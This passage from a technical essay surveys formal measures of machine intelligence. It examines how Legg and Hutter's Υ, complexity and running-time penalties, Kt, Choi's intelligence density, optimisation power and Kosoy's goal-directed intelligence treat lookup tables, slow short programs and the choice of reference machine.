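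Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered accurate models from agents that did well on average, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n.

The theorem doesn't exclude lookup tables. For a fixed depth there are only finitely many goals, and any success must come after some finite number of steps. As with Υ, a table can copy an optimal agent for long enough to capture nearly all of its chance of success on every goal. For any δ above zero, a large enough table therefore meets the requirement, and a researcher could recover the probabilities by querying it in the same way. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.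 If the requirement covered goals of every depth, no finite table could meet it, because the table would have to take its default action on infinitely many goals, including some that demand a different first action.

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without that condition, an agent could toss a coin for every choice between L and R and achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, but we would learn nothing from its choices.

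Cifuentes also covers environments that the agent can't fully see, but this result is weaker than it appears. After the first choice, an agent can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by wandering at random, because it has unlimited time. The goals also refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden environment.

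*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that even good average performance can require an agent to have memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but some event has a 90% chance of following one and a 10% chance of following the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish these histories must bet the same way after both. It wins half its bets on average, which is 44% fewer than the best agent, which wins 90%. If such pairs are common in the test, an agent can keep its average shortfall low only by remembering the difference. It can still do well without remembering differences that the test never examines.

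A table with a separate row for every history records all the differences, so it satisfies Nayebi's condition. Nayebi also proves that two agents with almost no shortfall must have equivalent memories, but only if neither memory makes distinctions that the tests don't require. This table violates that assumption because it treats every history as different. As with Altair's limit on length, an added requirement of economy, rather than good performance, excludes the table.

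### A weighted sum or success without end

Performance alone cannot exclude lookup tables if a finite number of tasks, each run for a finite number of steps, can account for all but an arbitrarily small share of the score. In that case, which includes Υ, some finite table will come arbitrarily close to any agent's score. Performance does exclude every finite table if an agent must succeed on infinitely many tasks that no single default action can handle.

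Whether good performance rules out a lookup table can depend on how the same tasks are scored. Suppose a multiplication test gives a total weight of 2^(−d) to all the questions in which the longer number has d digits. The weights add up to 1, so a table of the products of all numbers with up to ten digits, which has 10^20 entries, scores 99.9%. If the test instead requires correct answers to the same questions at every length, no finite table can pass.

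A designer who uses a weighted sum and wants tables to score lower therefore has to add something that depends on the program itself, such as a penalty for long programs. Requiring endless success rules out pure tables without a penalty, but no finite number of trials can confirm that an agent meets the requirement. Someone would have to examine the program and prove that it works at every length.

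## Choosing what to charge for and how much

A designer who keeps Υ's weighted sum but wants lookup tables to score lower has to decide what the penalty applies to, how to combine it with Υ, how large to make it and whether to count running time. With some formulas and penalty sizes, a program that does almost nothing ranks first.

### The complexity of the policy or the length of the program

Penalising the K of the agent's policy keeps the score dependent only on behaviour, but it barely affects a table that someone has copied from a short algorithm. Suppose the table stores the algorithm's action for every history of up to k steps and repeats one fixed action after that. A program can reproduce this behaviour by running the algorithm for k steps and then switching to the fixed action, so

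K(table's policy) ≤ ℓ(algorithm) + K(k) + c,

where c covers the switch and the fixed action. If the algorithm takes 10,000 bits, the other two terms might add a few hundred, however many entries the table has. At a price of one millionth per bit, the table would lose about 0.0003 more than the algorithm it copies.

Penalising stored length catches the copied table, but it makes the score depend on how someone wrote the program as well as on what it does. *Is Complexity an Illusion? (2024)* argues that complexity is a matter of form rather than function, and that it depends on interpretation. The first point isn't an objection here, since a designer who wants different scores for two programs with the same function has to measure their form. The second point is more serious, because someone has to decide what counts as part of the program.

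Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls this choice the system boundary. One of his examples is NumPy, a Python library of numerical routines. A programmer can solve a set of linear equations with one line that calls a NumPy function, but the code that solves them is in the library. If the boundary excludes libraries, an agent's builder can move a giant table into one, and the agent will receive almost no penalty for it.

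Measuring the agent's smallest possible compressed size would avoid penalising unused padding, but it would also let the copied table escape the penalty again. The designer therefore has to measure the program in the form in which it runs, even though this penalises padding.

### Four formulas and three agents

Suppose a designer has decided to penalise agents by stored length and compares three of them. A learner has a program of 10,000 bits and a Υ of 0.60. A lookup table of 10^30 bits has the same Υ, and a 20-bit program that always takes the same action has a Υ of 0.20.

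| Formula | Learner | Table | Constant action | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Learner and table |
| Subtract 10^(−6) per bit | 0.59 | about −10^24 | 0.19998 | Learner |
| Subtract 10^(−4) per bit | −0.40 | about −10^26 | 0.198 | Constant action |
| Divide by length | 0.00006 | 6 × 10^(−31) | 0.01 | Constant action |
| Multiply by 2^(−length) | 3 × 10^(−3011) | practically 0 | 0.0000002 | Constant action |
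| Cap of a million bits | 0.60 | Excluded | 0.20 | Learner |

All five penalties rank the table last or exclude it, but three of them rank the constant-action agent above the learner. When the penalty is subtracted, the constant-action agent overtakes the learner once the penalty exceeds about 0.00004 per bit, which is the learner's advantage in Υ (0.40) divided by its 9,980 extra bits.

Dividing Υ by program length leaves no penalty weight to adjust, and it favours tiny programs so heavily that better performance can't make up the difference. The constant-action agent scores 0.01, and because Υ is always below 1, no program longer than 100 bits can match that. Multiplying Υ by 2^(−length) is even harsher, because even a perfect agent's Υ would be at most five times the constant-action agent's, which offsets only 2.3 bits of extra length. A designer might choose this factor because Υ weights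 environments in the same way. But in Υ it only sets how much each task counts, whereas applied to the agent's own program it outweighs performance.

Both formulas become usable if the designer adds a scale. If the score halves with every 100,000 bits, for example, the learner gets 0.56, the constant-action agent still gets 0.20 and the table gets a score near zero. But the designer has to choose the scale, as with subtraction.

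The size of a penalty subtracted for each bit of an agent's program is difficult to choose because Υ gives complex environments so little weight. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of just under one millionth. If the penalty were one millionth per bit, perfect performance there wouldn't offset one extra bit of program. A general method of learning could still offset its penalty, since its gains add up over many environments, but knowledge that helps in only one complex environment could not.

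Lowering the penalty per bit far enough to allow such knowledge also weakens the penalty on tables. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 extra bits to do well in an environment with a complexity of 40 bits. The penalty would have to be below about 10^(−15) per bit for those bits to be worth storing. At that rate, the 436-megabyte table for the coin game would lose only about 0.000003. The table of 10^30 bits would still score far below zero, but many smaller tables would lose almost nothing.

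A cap on program length removes the need to decide how much reward should offset each extra bit. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a forum post, says that Υ has an "efficiency problem" because it puts no limit on the computing resources an agent may use. The post suggests looking for the most intelligent program of at most n bits. But a cap does not distinguish between programs within the limit, so small tables can still pass, and it excludes any program that is even one bit too long.

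The program that wins at a given penalty per bit would also win under a cap equal to its own length, because any program with a higher Υ and no more bits would have beaten it. But a program that wins under a cap may not win at any penalty. Suppose a designer adds a fourth agent with 5,000 bits and a Υ of 0.30. It wins under a cap of 5,000 bits. With subtraction, it beats the constant-action agent only if the penalty is below about 0.00002 per bit, and it beats the learner only if the penalty is above 0.00006, so it never wins. A designer who works under a fixed memory limit should therefore use a cap.

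### Programs that are short but slow

A penalty on length alone favours programs that search by brute force, as with Legg's short but uselessly slow predictor. Sunehag gives an example in which information and computation trade off exactly. A program tries strings of n bits in order until it finds the only one that passes a test. If the answer is the last string in the order, each bit of it supplied in advance halves the number of trials. When n is 40, the search takes about 1.1 trillion trials with no bits supplied, about a million with 20 and one with all 40. If the program has to store those bits, a length penalty always favours the version that stores none.

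Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, is an extreme case. The designer limits program length and computing time per action. At each step AIXItl runs every program within those limits and follows the one with the highest justified estimate of its future reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the aim as outperforming every program within the limits. However, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* adds that AIXItl may do worse than a program that acts well but whose estimates can't be justified.

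AIXItl's code needs only the search procedure and the two limits, so it can be much shorter than the programs it runs. But its computing time per action is proportional to 2 to the power of the maximum program length. To cover programs as long as the 10,000-bit learner, it would need about 10^3010 times as much computing time as the learner is allowed. If its code were 5,000 bits long and it had the same Υ as the learner, a length penalty would still rank it higher.

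Short programs aren't always slow, though. Another of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. A program that simulates every step needs 524,800 updates to work out one cell's value after 1,024 steps. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the answer is the sum of the cell's starting value and that of the cell the same number of places to its right, because the values in between cancel out. A short program can use this rule for every power of two without storing past results.

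Chess endgames often require the opposite trade-off. The rules of chess are short and determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw, but working out the results takes a great deal of computation. Many chess engines therefore store a table of results for positions with few pieces, and a length penalty would penalise them for that table.

### Putting time and length in the same units

Kt, a measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, the definition for an object x is

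Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ time(p), over all programs p that produce x.

The logarithm comes from Levin's universal search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time. A program that needs time(p) steps finishes after about 2^(ℓ(p)) × time(p) steps of the whole search, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ time(p). Each doubling of the running time therefore adds as much to this sum as one extra bit of program length.

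In Sunehag's search, the stored bits and the logarithm of the number of trials always add up to 40, so storing part of the answer no longer puts a program at a disadvantage. AIXItl also loses its advantage over the learner, because the factor of 2^10,000 in its computing time adds 10,000 bits. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because once a search has found one program that produces x, only finitely many others could have a lower total, and each can run for only a limited time before its total is no longer lower.

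Kt is harder to apply to agents than to strings. An agent acts many times, so the designer must decide whether "time" means the time taken by the slowest action, the average or the total. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks (2015)*, which adapts Levin's search to policies, points out that the original search assumes a fast way to check each result. When an agent or its task involves chance, one trial can't show how well the agent does, so a tester must estimate its expected performance.

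A designer also has to apply the formula to the program that the agent actually runs. Minimising over all programs with the same behaviour would again give the copied table a low penalty. If the original algorithm takes 10,000 bits and a trillion steps, the table's Kt is only slightly above 10,040.

Kt also gives running time very little weight compared with program length. Removing 100 bits from a program makes up for running it about 10^30 times as long. A designer who wants time to count for more can multiply its logarithm by a larger number. If each doubling of the running time added 10 bits instead of one, saving 100 bits would make up for a slowdown of only about 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics (2010)* treats K and Kt as two points on a continuum of measures that combine length and the logarithm of running time in different proportions, and notes that the same method works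 for other quantities, such as the most memory a program uses. The theory allows either weighting of time but doesn't determine which one a measure of intelligence should use.

### Dividing performance by resources, or limiting them

*Measuring Intelligence through Games (2011)* distinguishes two ways to include resources in a measure of intelligence. A designer can weight an agent's performance by the resources it uses, or give it a fixed budget and measure what it achieves.

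The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took the first approach. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. "Pragmatic" means that the designer chooses how much each environment and goal counts, instead of using the weights 2^(−K). "Efficient" means that the measure divides performance by the resources used. His later survey, *The General Theory of General Intelligence (2021)*, gives the full formula. For an agent that always uses the same resources on a given task, it reduces to

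score = the sum over all tasks of weight × expected reward ÷ Q,

where a task is a goal in an environment over some period, and Q is the amount of resources the agent uses on it. Q combines computing time, memory, energy and other resources in a single number. If the amount varies by chance, the formula averages over the possible values.

Each task's reward is divided by the resources used on that task, so tasks that need few resources dominate the score. Suppose an agent can earn full reward on two equally weighted tasks, using 1 unit of resources on the easy one and 100 on the hard one. Its score is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505. If it skipped the hard task and earned no reward there, its score would be 0.5. Solving the hard task doubles its total reward but raises its efficient intelligence by only 1%.

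The score also has no upper limit, because an agent in an environment that always gives full reward can do nothing and keep raising its score by using fewer resources. The formula suits someone who wants the most performance per unit of computing, but it can rank a trivial agent above a capable one, and Legg and Hutter's rat would score well on it.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, use limits instead of penalties. They start with bounded optimality, an idea from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A program runs on a particular computer for a fixed time at each step, say a hundredth of a second. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the computer takes a default action. The program can continue the same calculation at the next step, but it has lost a chance to act. Slowness therefore lowers its performance, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for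 computation time.

Orseau and Ring combine this idea with Legg's measure. In their first version, the agent has a fixed number of computing steps per interaction and a fixed amount of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data. They then make the agent part of its environment, so the environment can read and change the agent's code. In the final version, the environment also carries out the agent's computation and so determines how much computing the agent gets, which makes the separate time limit unnecessary.

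Orseau and Ring still limit the length of the agent's starting program. They search for the best one of at most l bits, where l is the number of bits that "we, as programmers, are ready to use" for it. Without this limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long, because the environment has not yet restricted the agent. After the first step, the program may grow beyond l if the environment allows it. The limit in effect caps what an agent starts with and excludes anything it learns later, so it doesn't count learned information twice.

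Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, which could be 100 cells on each side with a limit of 10,000 bits. Its score is how long a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. An agent that took too long to work out a defence would be hit before it finished.

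This approach naturally penalises an agent for taking time, but a designer needs a model of the environment to use it. Orseau and Ring say they greatly lack insight into the most important part of their equation, the universe we live in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence (2025)* doubts that the framework makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* also finds it too general without some constraints on the environment. A designer can still use the limit on starting length without the rest of the framework.

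### Counting answers per bit

Choi's proposal also divides by length, but it replaces reward with the number of different answers a system can give. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system as

log₂ N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other. C includes the program and its stored data, but excludes working memory, such as the paper on which someone does a long multiplication.

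Multiplication shows how the measure separates tables from algorithms. In Choi's example, a table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is 700 and the density is 6.6 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. A table for all numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, so at 7 bits each its density is about 0.0002 (Choi prints 0.00005, which seems to be a slip). Long multiplication needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules, for a total of 800. There are 10^(2n) questions for two n-digit numbers, so its density is about 6.6n ÷ 800, which is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for 100-digit numbers, and keeps growing with n.

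Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its number of independent outputs can grow without limit while its length stays fixed. The multiplication algorithm meets this condition, but tables and Choi's adder circuit do not. The circuit needs more components for longer numbers. For n-bit numbers, log₂ N is 2n and C also grows in proportion to n, so the density stays roughly constant. A short program that adds numbers of any length does know addition by this definition.

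At any fixed size, however, the density gives some odd rankings. Choi assigns 4 bits to a single XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. It has two possible outputs, so its density is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. The multiplication algorithm doesn't reach 0.25 until the numbers have 31 digits. Choi answers that growth matters, not the density at any one size. But growth only separates systems that know a subject from those that don't, and an enormous, wasteful program can meet that test as easily as a compact one. A designer who wants to rank programs by compactness has to use the density at a fixed size and accept its odd rankings.

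The measure also doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. Choi treats correctness as a separate question and accepts that a source of true randomness technically meets the condition for knowing. A program that gave a different wrong product for every pair of numbers could have the same density as one that multiplied correctly. Υ doesn't have this problem, because wrong answers earn less reward.

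C also depends on how the tester describes the system. Storing each number in a neural network with 32 bits instead of 16 halves the network's density, even if its answers stay the same. Choi compares this to physics, where different scales call for different variables, and points out that a constant factor doesn't affect growth. The factor still affects any ranking at a fixed size. General systems also tend to have a low density in any single subject, because they store so much about other subjects. Choi calls this the cost of breadth, but a measure of general intelligence that used the density in one subject would penalise generality.

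### A change of reference machine can reverse the ranking

All these lengths depend on the machine or programming language in which the tester measures them. Suppose the learner, with 10,000 bits and a Υ of 0.600, has a rival with 12,000 bits and a Υ of 0.605. At a price of one millionth per bit, the rival leads by 0.593 to 0.590. Now suppose the tester measures length on another machine, which has a built-in instruction for a procedure that takes up 5,000 bits of the learner's program. The learner's score rises to about 0.595 and it takes the lead. (This example uses the original machine for the weights on environments. Changing those too could also change each agent's Υ.)

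Subtracting a complexity penalty can at least limit how much the choice of machine affects the comparison between agents. If the designer measures each policy by its shortest program, changing the machine alters every length by at most some constant c, so it changes the gap between two agents by at most 2λc, where λ is the penalty per bit. With a c of 1,000 bits and a penalty of one millionth per bit, the gap can change by at most 0.002, so the learner, which leads the constant-action agent by 0.39, would stay ahead. If the designer instead multiplied each score by 2^(−length), the same change of machine could multiply the ratio between two scores by as much as 2^2000.

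Stored length offers no such protection, since a designer can build the table into the machine as a one-bit program, as Hibbard's method does with chess. If programs for the old machine need one extra bit to run on the new one, the learner's length rises from 10,000 to 10,001 bits. The table's length falls from 10^30 bits to 1, because the tester now counts its contents as part of the machine. The table then beats the learner whether the tester subtracts length from the score, divides by it or multiplies by 2^(−length), and it passes any cap.

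An obvious response is to require a simple machine. In a comment under *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, the post's author recommends the lambda calculus, a minimal system for defining functions, because simpler machines bring the weights on environments closer to Occam's razor. A simple machine would also make it hard to hide a giant table in the machine itself. Comparisons between agents whose lengths differ by a few thousand bits could still be disputed, and the tester would have to choose the machine before seeing the agents.

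### Reporting performance and resources separately

A tester can avoid choosing a penalty for complexity by reporting performance, program length and running time separately. In the three-agent example, the learner is better than the table because it has the same Υ and a far shorter program. The learner also performs better than the constant-action agent but has a longer program, so those two remain unranked. Someone who has to choose between them can decide whether the better performance justifies the extra 9,980 bits for a particular purpose.

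Counting running time as well as size could in principle help a lookup table, since looking up an answer is usually quick. But a table of 10^30 bits would be about 10 kilometres across even in very dense storage, and light takes about 33 microseconds to cover that distance, long enough for an ordinary processor to carry out tens of thousands of steps. Smaller tables can be faster than the algorithms they replace, and reporting running time separately shows that advantage.

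Goertzel's 2021 survey mentions an alternative to dividing by resources, which is to treat performance and the use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives and look for agents that can't improve on one without getting worse on another.

In a related but more detailed approach, Sunehag fixes how much information a system may receive about a task and records the performance it can reach with each amount of computing. He calls this record the system's grasp of the task. One system dominates another if it needs no more computing to reach any performance level the other can reach. If one needs less computing for an adequate result and the other needs less for an excellent one, neither dominates, and no single number can describe the difference without favouring one of them.

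A report can present reliability in the same way. Sunehag considers two states of a language model, one that succeeds on 10% of its attempts and one that succeeds on 40%. Each attempt takes the same amount of computing. To have at least a 90% chance of success, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. Both can produce a correct answer, so reporting only the best answer would make them look equal.

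*Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) makes the choice of resource explicit. Legg and Hutter's measure takes rewards as given, whereas McCane derives them from the environment and a chosen resource, such as program length, running time or energy. Each resource produces a different reward. McCane also proposes scoring agents separately on competence, which compares their performance with the best possible, and learning efficiency, which is how quickly their competence improves with experience. An agent that starts with stored answers and one that learns them could therefore end with the same competence but differ in learning efficiency.

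The choice of resource also affects whether the measure can be computed. McCane proves that a computer can find intervention complexity in polynomial time when the resource is the number of actions, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. When the resource is program length, the measure is uncomputable without an oracle, a hypothetical source of answers that no program can work out. A tester who needs exact figures may therefore prefer to count actions, even if program length addresses the concern about lookup tables more directly.

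Separate reporting also lets us ask how short a program can be if it has to reach a Υ of at least x in at most y steps of computing. The answer, k(x, y), makes an agent's length more informative by giving us a minimum to compare it with. If the shortest program that could match the learner's score and speed took 9,000 bits, the learner's 10,000 would be close to the minimum. A table of 10^30 bits with the same score and speed would be wasteful, whatever the penalty per bit.

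With unlimited computing, k should be small even for many high scores, because a short program can approximate AIXI by brute force. As the computing limit tightens, a program must store more of what it would otherwise compute. Sunehag's work-bounded complexity measures this trade-off for a given system as the length of the shortest input that lets the system reach a certain performance within a certain amount of work. In his search for a 40-bit string, a search limited to a million trials needs 21 bits of the answer in advance, and one limited to 1,000 trials needs 31. Nobody can calculate k exactly for agents, but any working program sets an upper limit on k for the score and computing time it achieves.

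## Measures that use program length as their unit

A measure can also score an agent by the length of the shortest program that could match its performance. The measure then credits program length instead of penalising it. An agent scores highly if only long programs can do as well, and extra length that doesn't improve its performance doesn't raise its score.

### Optimisation power

A simpler measure, optimisation power, introduces the idea. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures success by how rare it is. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

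optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

An agent that achieves the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes has an optimisation power of 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the optimisation power is about 20 bits. The calculation can also weight outcomes by how likely they are when nobody is trying to influence the result.

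An agent's optimisation power doesn't depend on how much effort the agent spends. An agent that finds the best of 1,024 outcomes by trying them all gets 10 bits, and so does one that goes straight to it. One reader objected that the score therefore depends mostly on the size of the problem. Yudkowsky doesn't equate optimisation power with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

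The calculation also requires knowing what the agent prefers. Any sequence of 30 coin flips would show 30 bits of optimisation power if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore attributes a goal to something only if doing so shortens the description of what happens by more bits than it takes to describe the goal and how powerfully the thing pursues it. Specifying one sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, whether as a goal or as a result, so the goal saves nothing. We don't need a goal to describe a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" is already short.

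### Scoring an agent by its simplest rival

The same calculation works if we treat the agent's policy as the outcome. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) suggests giving simple policies more weight, so that a goal takes more optimisation power if only complex policies can achieve it. Suppose a policy with a complexity of K bits has a weight of 2^(−K). If the simplest policy that does as well as the agent has a complexity of 100 bits, that policy alone has a weight of 2^(−100), so the agent's optimisation power is at most 100 bits. The bound would be about 90 bits if 1,000 policies of that complexity did equally well.

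Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a plan for a mathematical theory of agents, uses the complexity of the simplest such policy directly. Call any policy that does at least as well as the agent a rival. The agent has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal and some prior, every rival satisfies

K(rival) ≥ g + K(goal, prior).

A goal is a computable rule that gives every complete history a value between 0 and 1. A prior is an Occam weighting of environments, like the one in Υ, and a policy's performance is the average value it achieves under that weighting. K(goal, prior) is the number of bits needed to describe both. The agent's score is the highest g that any choice of goal and prior allows:

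g(π) = the largest value of K(simplest rival) − K(goal, prior).

The definition addresses two limitations that Kosoy sees in Υ. One is that Υ depends heavily on the reference machine, whereas changing the machine used to measure these complexities alters g by at most a constant. The other is that Υ gives credit only to agents that pursue the reward it specifies. A chess program that tries to lose as quickly as possible could be extremely good at it and still earn no reward for winning. Kosoy's definition allows losing to be the goal, and this takes about as many bits to describe as winning.

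### The agent's own complexity limits its score

An agent does as well as itself, so it is one of its own rivals. The simplest rival therefore can't be more complex than the agent's policy, and for whichever goal and prior give the highest score,

g(π) ≤ K(π) − K(goal, prior).

If a policy has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the goal and prior take 500 bits to describe, the score is at most 9,500. It reaches that limit only if no simpler policy does as well. A 20-bit program that always takes the same action can't score above 20 under any goal. Kosoy suggests reading g as "how many of the bits needed to describe" the policy contribute to its agency.

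Subtracting the policy's complexity from this score would cancel the credit. The 10,000-bit agent would drop from 9,500 to −500 and rank below the constant-action program, which would drop from about zero to about −20. No agent could get a positive score. A smaller penalty, such as half a bit per bit of complexity, would leave the 10,000-bit agent ahead but take away more than half its credit for doing something no simpler policy can do.

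*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) uses the same limit to compare agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world with agents that, like AIXI, treat themselves as separate from it. An AIXI-like agent could represent the first view only with a hypothesis that includes its own source code. The code of an agent with a score of 1,000 is at least 1,000 bits long, so under an Occam prior such a hypothesis starts with a probability of roughly 2^(−1000) or less. An intelligent agent that begins with the second view would therefore need a lot of data to learn the first. An intelligent agent that begins with the first view would also need a lot of data to learn the second, because translating the second view into Kosoy and Appel's framework requires the agent's source code too.

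"The best policy for this goal and this prior" describes a policy in only slightly more bits than the goal and prior themselves, but this description is a usable program only if a computer can evaluate the prior. No program can evaluate an Occam weighting of all computable environments, so the limit need not keep every score low under that prior. For a single known environment, brute-force search does produce a near-optimal policy of complexity at most K(μ) + c, so knowledge of one environment can't produce a high score in this way.

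AIXI has no computable rival for its goal and prior, so its score is infinite. Computable agents can have arbitrarily high scores. For a fixed goal and prior, the simplest policy that outperforms every policy of up to n bits must itself need more than n bits, and all its rivals are at least as complex. Its score is therefore at least its own complexity minus the fixed complexity of the goal and prior.

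### What a lookup table can earn

Like Υ, Kosoy's score depends only on behaviour. A table that exactly copies a 10,000-bit algorithm gets the same score as the algorithm, with no penalty for size even if the table takes up 10^30 bits. A table that stops copying after k steps can't score more than a few hundred bits above the algorithm's length, so its size adds almost nothing to its score.

A harder case is the coin-game table whose 1.74 billion entries were filled in by rolling dice. Its policy has a complexity of about 2.8 billion bits, because each entry is a random choice among three guesses. If the goal is to guess correctly, the few lines of code that count past results do better, so the table's score can't exceed the length of that code. If the goal is to give exactly the table's responses, any rival program needs about 2.8 billion bits, but so does the description of the goal.

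Stored facts about one particular environment cancel out in the same way. The agent with 1,000 coin flips built in stores them in 474 compressed bits. Another agent that predicts those flips equally well needs about 474 bits of information about them, but so does a prior that gives that sequence a high probability. Under a simpler prior, which doesn't give the sequence a high probability, storing it brings almost no advantage.

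Kosoy's score therefore doesn't reward a table for its size, but a designer who wants the table to score below the algorithm it copies would still have to consider stored length. The designer could avoid penalising useful complexity by penalising only the bits that a program stores beyond the K of its policy. The copied table would then be penalised for nearly all its 10^30 bits, and the algorithm for almost none. K is incomputable, so a tester could only estimate the penalty.

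### Goals made to order

The score would be meaningless without the deduction for the goal and prior, because any policy is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly what that policy does. Kosoy cites Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue on this basis that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals.

The objection applies even to complicated policies. A short piece of code, called a wrapper, can turn any deterministic policy into a goal by giving a reward only while the agent has done exactly what the policy would do. A short program can also recover the policy from the goal by checking which action continues the reward. Any way of compressing one therefore also compresses the other, so the two have almost the same complexity. A critic concluded that a policy could never be much more complex than its goal, so the score could never be high.

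Kosoy replies that this is true only of the made-to-order goal, and that other goals can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose a policy has a complexity of 5,000 bits and its made-to-order goal takes 5,050. With that goal, the difference is at best −50. If another goal and its prior take 800 bits and no policy simpler than 4,000 bits does as well, the difference is 3,200. The score uses the larger difference. A policy that has only its made-to-order goal typically scores about zero, however complex it is.

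Priors built to protect a particular policy, such as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, fail for the same reason. Describing such a prior requires describing the policy, and the length of that description cancels the credit. A prior that punishes everything except doing nothing has a short description, but a program that does nothing is equally short, so there is no credit.

This reply shows that many policies can't earn a high score, but not that a high-scoring agent has only one goal. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two goals, the goals must be nearly equivalent, meaning that each is locally a rescaled version of the other. A reader found a problem, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. Changing the value of histories that follow an action the agent never takes can produce a different goal with the same best policy. This matters more for inferring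 an agent's goal than for measuring its intelligence, because the score only requires a goal that fits.

### Putting a price on computation

A short program with unlimited time causes a more serious problem. Another reader of Kosoy's article considered programs that approximate AIXI by brute force. Such a program consists of a search routine, a goal, a prior and a number that sets how thoroughly it searches. The number can be extremely large and still have a short description, because functions such as Ackermann's produce enormous outputs from small inputs.

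Suppose the search routine takes 2,000 bits and the number takes 50. The goal and prior also add to the program's length, but the formula subtracts them. The program therefore scores at most about 2,050 on its own goal, even if it achieves that goal almost perfectly. The program also limits the scores of weaker agents, because it is a rival to every agent that it matches. A system that stores trillions of bits might score no more than 2,050 on that goal.

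The reader presented the argument as a heuristic, not a proof, but Kosoy called it an important point and expected the version that ignores computation to be "only a toy model". A more realistic version would replace K with a measure that also counts computation.

In one such measure, a program runs once and produces a circuit, which then chooses the agent's actions and carries a finite memory from one step to the next. The cost is a weighted sum of five quantities:

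- the length of the program;
- the logarithm of the time it takes to produce the circuit;
- the memory it uses to do so;
- the logarithm of the circuit's size, which stands for the computing time per action;
- the space the circuit needs, which depends on its depth and on how much it has to remember.

For a neural network, the second and third quantities correspond to training and the last two to running the trained network. The logarithms make searching through n bits count about as much as storing them, as in Levin's Kt. The designer chooses how much each quantity counts relative to a bit of program length.

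Those penalties have a large effect on the score. Suppose 400,000 bits (50,000 bytes) of training code produce a billion-byte network that plays chess. A 2,000-bit program could instead search every line of play 80 turns ahead. With about 30 choices per turn, there are roughly 10^118 lines, which take about 393 doublings of computing time to search. If only program length and time count, and each doubling adds one bit, the search totals about 2,400 bits. It would presumably play at least as well as the network, so the network could score no more than 2,400 for winning at chess. At 1,000 bits per doubling, the search's total and the network's limit would both be about 395,000 bits.

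A designer who adopts this version must therefore decide how heavily to weight computing, just as the designer of an ordinary penalty must. Here, though, the weight applies to the agent's rivals as well as to the agent. An agent doesn't lose points for being slow or long, but it earns fewer points if a rival that uses little computing can match it.

### Probability versions and open questions

Kosoy also gives two versions that return to optimisation power. The first replaces the complexity of the simplest rival with −log₂ of the probability that a random policy would do as well, where simpler policies are more likely. It then subtracts K(goal, prior) and uses the best choice of goal and prior, as before. The second divides 1 by that probability for every pair of goal and prior, averages the results with more weight on simpler pairs, and takes the logarithm.

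The two versions differ when an agent does well at many things. Suppose that for one pair of goal and prior, which takes 10 bits to describe, a random policy matches the agent with probability 2^(−50). The first version gives 50 − 10 = 40 bits. If the same is true of 1,000 such pairs, the first version still gives 40 bits because it counts only the best pair, but the second gives about 50.

The first probability version can't exceed either the simplest-rival version or the averaging version by more than a constant. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether all three always agree to within a constant, and slightly prefers the simplest-rival version because more is known about it. It is easy to check that AIXI's score is infinite, that a policy's own complexity limits its score, that computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, and that changing the machine has only a small effect.

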